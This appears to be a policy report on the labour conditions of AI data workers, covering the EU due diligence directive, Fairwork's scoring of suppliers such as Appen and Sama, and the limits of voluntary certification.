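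A lead firm might also decide that leaving Kenya is easier than improving conditions there. Moving the work to India or the Philippines would not remove its duties, since the directive applies wherever the supplier is. But when a company assesses risk, it has to consider how well a country enforces its own laws. That gives it a reason to prefer countries that need less checking, which may not be the ones that most need the jobs.

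The directive treats suspending a supplier as a last resort. The company must first consider whether suspension would do much more harm than the original problem, and if it goes ahead, it must give reasonable notice and limit the damage. These rules apply when harm at the supplier is the reason for stopping. If they had been in force in April 2026, Meta could have said that it no longer needed Sama's annotation. The workers would then have had to argue that leaving so abruptly was itself a harmful purchasing practice, an argument no court has tested.

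Suppliers fear that lead firms will demand higher standards and keep the price the same. The directive addresses this in part by protecting small and medium-sized suppliers. Lead firms must give them fair contracts, generally have to pay for outside checks on these suppliers, and may have to offer financial support if the new standards threaten their survival. A supplier as small as Humans in the Loop would benefit, but the big BPO companies don't get these protections. Their protection depends on how strictly regulators interpret "purchasing practices". If regulators accept a new contract clause as enough, these companies will have to fund higher wages themselves, perhaps by hiring fewer people.

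European politicians wrote the directive for people who can't vote for them. It requires lead firms to consult affected workers and their unions when looking for harm, planning a response and designing a remedy. But the 2026 amendments removed the separate duty to consult them before suspending a supplier, which is the decision most likely to put them out of work. The ILO has a better claim to speak for workers, because their representatives negotiate and vote on its conventions, but it can't fine Meta. Kenyan data workers have shown in court that they want Meta held responsible for their conditions, so Graham isn't imposing an idea they reject. They may well disagree with European regulators about how much risk to their jobs is acceptable.

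### Where data workers fit in AI governance

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main AI law, does little for data workers. It mentions annotation and labelling in its data-quality rules for high-risk systems, and it makes developers of general-purpose models document where their training data came from and how they prepared it. The code of practice for those models, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Neither the Act nor the code sets any standard for the pay, hours or health of the people who label the data. Where the Act does protect workers, it mainly covers people whose employers use AI to manage them.

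Johnston finds the same emphasis in AI regulation generally, which tends to address harm from using AI and neglect harm from making it. The CSDDD instead covers the making of a product or service, and afterwards only its distribution, transport and storage. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had urged the EU to include harm from the use of technology, but the final text leaves most of it out. So an AI company that treats its annotators well could satisfy the CSDDD while selling a dangerous model.

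Graham argues for regulation because of harm that data workers already suffer. Speaking to Context, he discussed pay, monitoring and insecure jobs, and did not mention the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control. His proposals would be just as justified if AI never did so. He and his co-authors appear to have had no direct published exchange with researchers who work on existential risk, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent catastrophe.

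Those researchers have a strong case for their priorities. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who accepts that comparison has reason to work on safety first, even if they think catastrophe unlikely, because extinction can't be undone and would kill data workers along with everyone else. Labour abuse is also a familiar problem, with unions, courts and long-established laws to draw on, whereas nobody has a proven way to control a system much more capable than its makers. Johnston wants more attention for supply chains but accepts that harm from using AI is harder to regulate than harm from making it, and that existing trade, environmental and labour laws offer more to build on in the second case.

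This is a good argument about where the next safety researcher should work, but a poor one against a due diligence law. The two causes compete for legislators' time, but inspecting a supplier's payroll takes different skills from testing a model. Paying data workers more wouldn't drain safety budgets either, since the market for data collection and labelling is small compared with what the largest developers spend on data centres.

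Safety work relies on data workers. Johnston cites a 2023 Time magazine investigation that found OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers processed violent and psychologically harmful text. A developer that relies on these workers to mark what its model should refuse has a practical reason to care whether they are exhausted, traumatised or too afraid of dismissal to report a mistake.

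## Procurement standards and Fairwork certification

A lead firm that wants better conditions for data workers before the EU directive applies in 2029 can act through its own purchasing, as Graham hopes it will. This can involve three tools:

- A public score rates a supplier. Appen's site in the Philippines, for example, has 4 out of 10.
- A purchasing rule is a condition that a buyer writes into its contracts, such as a living wage for everyone who works on its project.
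- A certificate is a time-limited mark that a lead firm earns for a defined project after an outside assessment.

Scores and certificates matter mostly when they lead buyers to adopt purchasing rules, since a buyer can read a score without acting on it. Such rules change what a supplier must do to get paid.

### How Fairwork scores a supplier

The Fairwork AI Principles grew out of a consultation with governments, companies, unions and researchers in 2022. Fairwork then revised them after fieldwork at Sama and at Amazon's British warehouses. Each of the five principles is worth two points.

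| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the legal minimum wage for all hours, on time and in full | At least the local living wage |
| Conditions | Protection from the risks of the job, including traumatic content | Paid leave, and help with health costs where the state doesn't cover them |
| Contracts | Clear contracts that last at least as long as the project | Secure employment, with a permanent contract on offer after three years |
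| Management | No bullying or discrimination, and a right to appeal | Limits on surveillance, and explanations of decisions made by AI |
| Representation | A collective voice for workers and a written willingness to bargain with them | A real role in running the company, or a recognised union or workers' body and steps towards a collective agreement |

A company can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first. A missing point means that Fairwork couldn't find enough proof of compliance, which doesn't prove a breach.

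Fairwork's researchers start with public documents, then ask managers for contracts and policies, and survey or interview workers in confidence. They pay workers for their time and don't aim for a representative sample. The company sees a provisional score and can submit more evidence or change its policies before the score is final. A published score therefore describes a company after several months of coaching. Conditions may well be worse at a similar supplier that Fairwork has never visited.

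### Appen in the Philippines

Fairwork (2025) assessed Appen's office in Imus, near Manila, where about 1,400 people labelled data and moderated content. Appen let the researchers visit and sent their invitation to all staff. The researchers received 129 valid survey responses, from about 9% of the workforce, and interviewed 14 workers at length.

Base pay was about ₱644 a day, 15% above the legal minimum of ₱560, and allowances brought it to ₱743. The IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, put the region's living wage at ₱1,146. Appen argued that this figure was for a whole family, but IBON advised Fairwork to apply it to each worker because nobody can estimate how many earners each household has. Appen has a point, since two people on its base pay would together earn more than ₱1,146, but a single parent would earn less. Of those surveyed, 57% said they worried about living costs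 most of the time or always. Fairwork gave Appen one point for pay.

Fairwork gave Appen no points for conditions or contracts. Some projects track "tool time", a measure of active work that stops counting after two minutes without activity. One annotator said workers ask colleagues to click their mouse while they go to the toilet. When a client has no tasks, Appen can send people home without pay. Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, but the same annotator had gone months without pay. Nearly half of the workers surveyed had been there for three years or more, yet Appen didn't offer them permanent contracts.

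Appen earned both points for management and one for representation, bringing its total to 4 out of 10. The first management point is open to question because it requires that workers don't suffer for raising concerns, and one man told the researchers he had seen people "let go after they complained". But other workers described supportive managers and thought the company's policies worked.

Appen made 15 changes during the assessment. It gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, stopped using software that could monitor workers' screens, and deleted a clause that let it collect data on their union membership. It didn't raise pay to a living wage or end unpaid time off.

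### Do the improvements last?

Fairwork has published assessments of three other data work suppliers. The scores by principle follow the order of pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation.

| Supplier | Evidence from people | Score by principle | Total | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, 2023 | 46 interviews, including managers | 2+2+1+0+0 | 5 | 24 |
| Sama, 2025 | 32 workers | 1+1+1+0+0 | 3 | 22 |
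| Humans in the Loop, 2025 | 19 survey responses, 6 interviews | 2+1+1+2+0 | 6 | 14 |
| Appen, 2025 | 129 survey responses, 14 interviews | 1+0+0+2+1 | 4 | 15 |
| Tinkogroup, 2026 | 23 survey responses, 8 interviews | Not published | Not published | 15 |

The number of changes is a poor measure of progress, because a new web page counts as much as a pay rise. The most valuable change at Humans in the Loop was the new €5 minimum, but Alyanak and colleagues note that the company had intended to raise pay before it met Fairwork. Many of the smaller changes follow Fairwork's recommendations so closely that the assessment very probably caused them.

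Sama is the only one of these suppliers that Fairwork has assessed twice. It invited the researchers to assess it in 2023, when it already had B Corp certification, which is given to companies that meet social and environmental standards. In *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) reported that Sama at first appeared to meet none of the principles. Workers described unpaid overtime, one-month contracts, sexual harassment and a "culture of fear". Sama then made or promised 24 changes, including a living wage for about 4,000 workers, and finished with 5 out of 10.

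Two years later, Sama's score fell to 3, and Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that the company had kept seven of the 24 promises. Sama had not made one-year contracts the default, and its living wage calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. This time the company refused to let the researchers visit its sites or survey all staff, so they found workers through unions, other organisations and social media.

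Conditions may not have worsened as much as that drop suggests. Fairwork based its 2023 score partly on promises, but in 2025 it counted only policies and practices already in place and promises that had led to concrete improvements. Some gains had lasted, such as the end of screen monitoring. Contracts now ran for as long as the project, but this gave workers little security when Meta ended its annotation contract in April 2026. Fairwork also deserves credit for publishing a lower score for a company whose improvement it had praised.

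Tinkogroup, registered in Estonia, has about 55 freelancers, mostly in Ukraine. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) credits it with new rules on safety, harassment and workers' data. Average earnings of about $387 a month were still below local living wage estimates, and workers had no paid leave. Fairwork says there that it publishes scores, but also that a final report needn't disclose one, and it gave none for Tinkogroup. Its recommendations cover six of the ten points, which suggests a score of about 4, but buyers should be given the actual score.

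### What counts as representation

Appen earned its representation point after management agreed to set up an Engagement Forum. The forum meets monthly during paid working hours, and members elect its leaders each year. Appen also added a sentence to its induction material saying that it respects workers' right to organise and bargain under Philippine law.

Humans in the Loop has an advisory board with a worker from each country, but staff chose the members from applications, and some subcontracted workers had never heard of it. The company earned no point because it had not clearly stated that it would recognise and bargain with an independent workers' body. Sama had a written policy supporting unions and collective bargaining, but it earned no point either because managers ran its meetings and workers said they were afraid to organise.

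The difference between Appen and Sama therefore partly reflects a judgement about workers' fear and who controls the meetings. Fairwork's 2026 principles define a collective body as independent, led by workers and free from company control. A forum that exists because management agreed to it might not meet that definition. None of the suppliers earned the second point, which recognising a union would help them earn. A buyer that looked only at total scores would rank Humans in the Loop first, although its workers had no guaranteed way to bargain.

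### Putting standards into contracts

A purchasing rule could avoid this problem by requiring particular points instead of a minimum total. A lead firm might insist on a living wage and a written commitment to bargain with a union, whatever the supplier's other scores. The lead firm would also have to change the terms it offers suppliers. Raising Appen's daily pay from ₱743 to IBON's ₱1,146 would be a 54% increase, which a supplier is unlikely to fund unless its clients pay more. To end unpaid time off, clients might have to guarantee a minimum amount of work or pay for idle days.

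Humans in the Loop checks, on a small scale, how its partner organisations pay workers. It caps the partners' deductions and asks at least 10% of workers each quarter how much they actually received. It also collects the signed terms that workers got for each project, and pays the partner only after resolving any discrepancies. Large lead firms could copy these checks, but their suppliers would have to let them contact workers directly.

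The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, has published guidance for companies that commission data work. It recommends paying above the local living wage, testing tasks before launch, and giving workers clear instructions and a way to reach the people who set the task. A project manager can use this advice without hiring an assessor. But the guidance is voluntary and provides no independent check on whether a company has followed it.

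Another proposal is for universities to use Fairwork scores when they buy AI. This would be simple for a research group that orders annotation from Humans in the Loop, which lists University College London among its clients. It would be harder for a university that buys chatbot licences, because the scores cover data work suppliers rather than OpenAI or Google. The university would have to ask the developer which suppliers it uses, and many of those contracts are confidential.

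Universities have used this kind of pressure before. In 2009 dozens of American universities ended or suspended licensing deals with the clothing company Russell Athletic after it closed a unionised factory in Honduras. Russell agreed that year to rehire about 1,200 workers. The universities had unusual power because Russell needed permission to print their names on its clothes. An AI developer would lose much less from one university's cancelled subscription, so universities would probably have to buy as a group.

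### What a certificate covers

Fairwork launched certification in 2025. A non-profit spun out of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center now runs it, with Graham as executive director. According to Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI*, a lead firm applies for a defined project or body of work, which can include annotation, content moderation or customer support. The firm must identify its suppliers and let Fairwork contact their workers. If a supplier refuses access, as Sama did in 2025, certification can't go ahead.

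There are two levels:

- **Fairwork Onboard** lasts 12 months. Fairwork has examined the project and heard from workers, and the firm has accepted the findings and a binding plan, with deadlines, to correct the problems.
- **Fairwork Endorsed** requires the firm to carry out the plan and remedy the harm, and Fairwork to verify the results. It lasts as long as the firm keeps making progress.

The stages up to an agreed plan take roughly five to nine months. Fairwork can suspend or revoke a certificate, and anyone using the mark must state its level, scope and expiry. Fairwork publishes a report only if publication has been agreed.

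Fairwork names no certified lead firm on its site. Its case studies cover two suppliers, Sama and Humans in the Loop. Fairwork also claims to have improved conditions for more than 16 million workers, but the data work suppliers it has assessed account for only about 5,000 people. Nearly all of the 16 million must therefore come from its ratings of other companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms.

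The client appears to pay for certification, as Fairwork offers each company a quote based on the number of suppliers, their locations and the depth of the work. By contrast, Germany's development ministry funded Fairwork's research on Appen, Sama and Tinkogroup, and none of the three companies contributed money. The certifier is a non-profit with no commercial stake in any single decision, but it will need repeat clients if it relies on fees.

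### The case against voluntary certification

Companies choose whether to apply for certification. A lead firm with badly treated workers can decline to apply, and one with mixed practices can submit its best project. Fairwork says it will reject a scope too narrow for a credible assessment, but it doesn't define how narrow that is. Public scores are less exposed to this problem, because Fairwork can score a company from documents and worker interviews even if managers won't cooperate. It could score more of the 116 BPO companies on its map this way.

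Confidentiality is a more serious weakness. A company that pays only for an audit can keep the results to itself, and even a certified firm can withhold the details. A union in Nairobi might see that Meta has a Fairwork mark but not learn which suppliers it covers or what Meta has promised to fix. Fairwork may have to allow some secrecy to get large companies to take part, but it could still require every certified firm to publish the suppliers' names and the correction plan, while protecting the workers who gave evidence.

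Onboard also lets a firm advertise before it has fixed anything. Fairwork responds that firms need a reason to start and that the mark expires after a year. But Fairwork is inconsistent about what earns the mark. Its *Certification Pathways* reserves badges for companies that pursue full certification, while its *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* also lists Onboard under the audit-only option. If a one-off audit is enough, the mark shows little more than that a company paid for an audit.

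The clothing industry, which Graham uses as his model for holding buyers responsible, gives more reason for caution. Nike responded to the sweatshop campaigns by inspecting its suppliers. In 2007 the political scientist Richard Locke and his colleagues studied Nike's audit records and found that conditions at almost 80% of suppliers had stayed the same or got worse. In 2012 auditors certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi to a respected labour standard, a few weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people.

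Fairwork's methods are better than a short factory inspection. In 2023 its researchers interviewed some Sama workers without the company's knowledge and heard about abuses that the B Corp process had not prevented. Sama later renewed its B Corp certification, according to National Law Review's *Sama Achieves B Corp Recertification and Releases 2024 Impact Report*. But better evidence doesn't solve the problem of enforcement. If a firm certified by Fairwork breaks its promises, the penalty Fairwork describes is losing a voluntary certification.

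The Bangladesh Accord had stronger enforcement than Fairwork certification. Clothing brands and unions signed it in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited factories in the building before the collapse. The Accord required brands to help make repairs affordable, published inspection results and let unions take brands to binding arbitration, which they did. UNI Global Union, which later launched the content moderators' alliance in Nairobi, was one of the signatories. The Accord covered building safety rather than wages, and brands agreed to it only after a disaster. Still, a similar agreement for data work would let workers' unions enforce its terms themselves, which Fairwork's certificate doesn't.

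Fairwork accepts that voluntary improvement isn't enough. In the Tinkogroup assessment, it warns that gains from scoring alone "may remain partial or temporary" and offers certification as a way to build standards into purchasing. In the Appen assessment, it goes further, saying that poor practices "underline the need for regulation to compel change". A lead firm that only wants the cheapest annotation has no reason to apply for a certificate, so only a law or a union strong enough to bargain with it will change how it buys.
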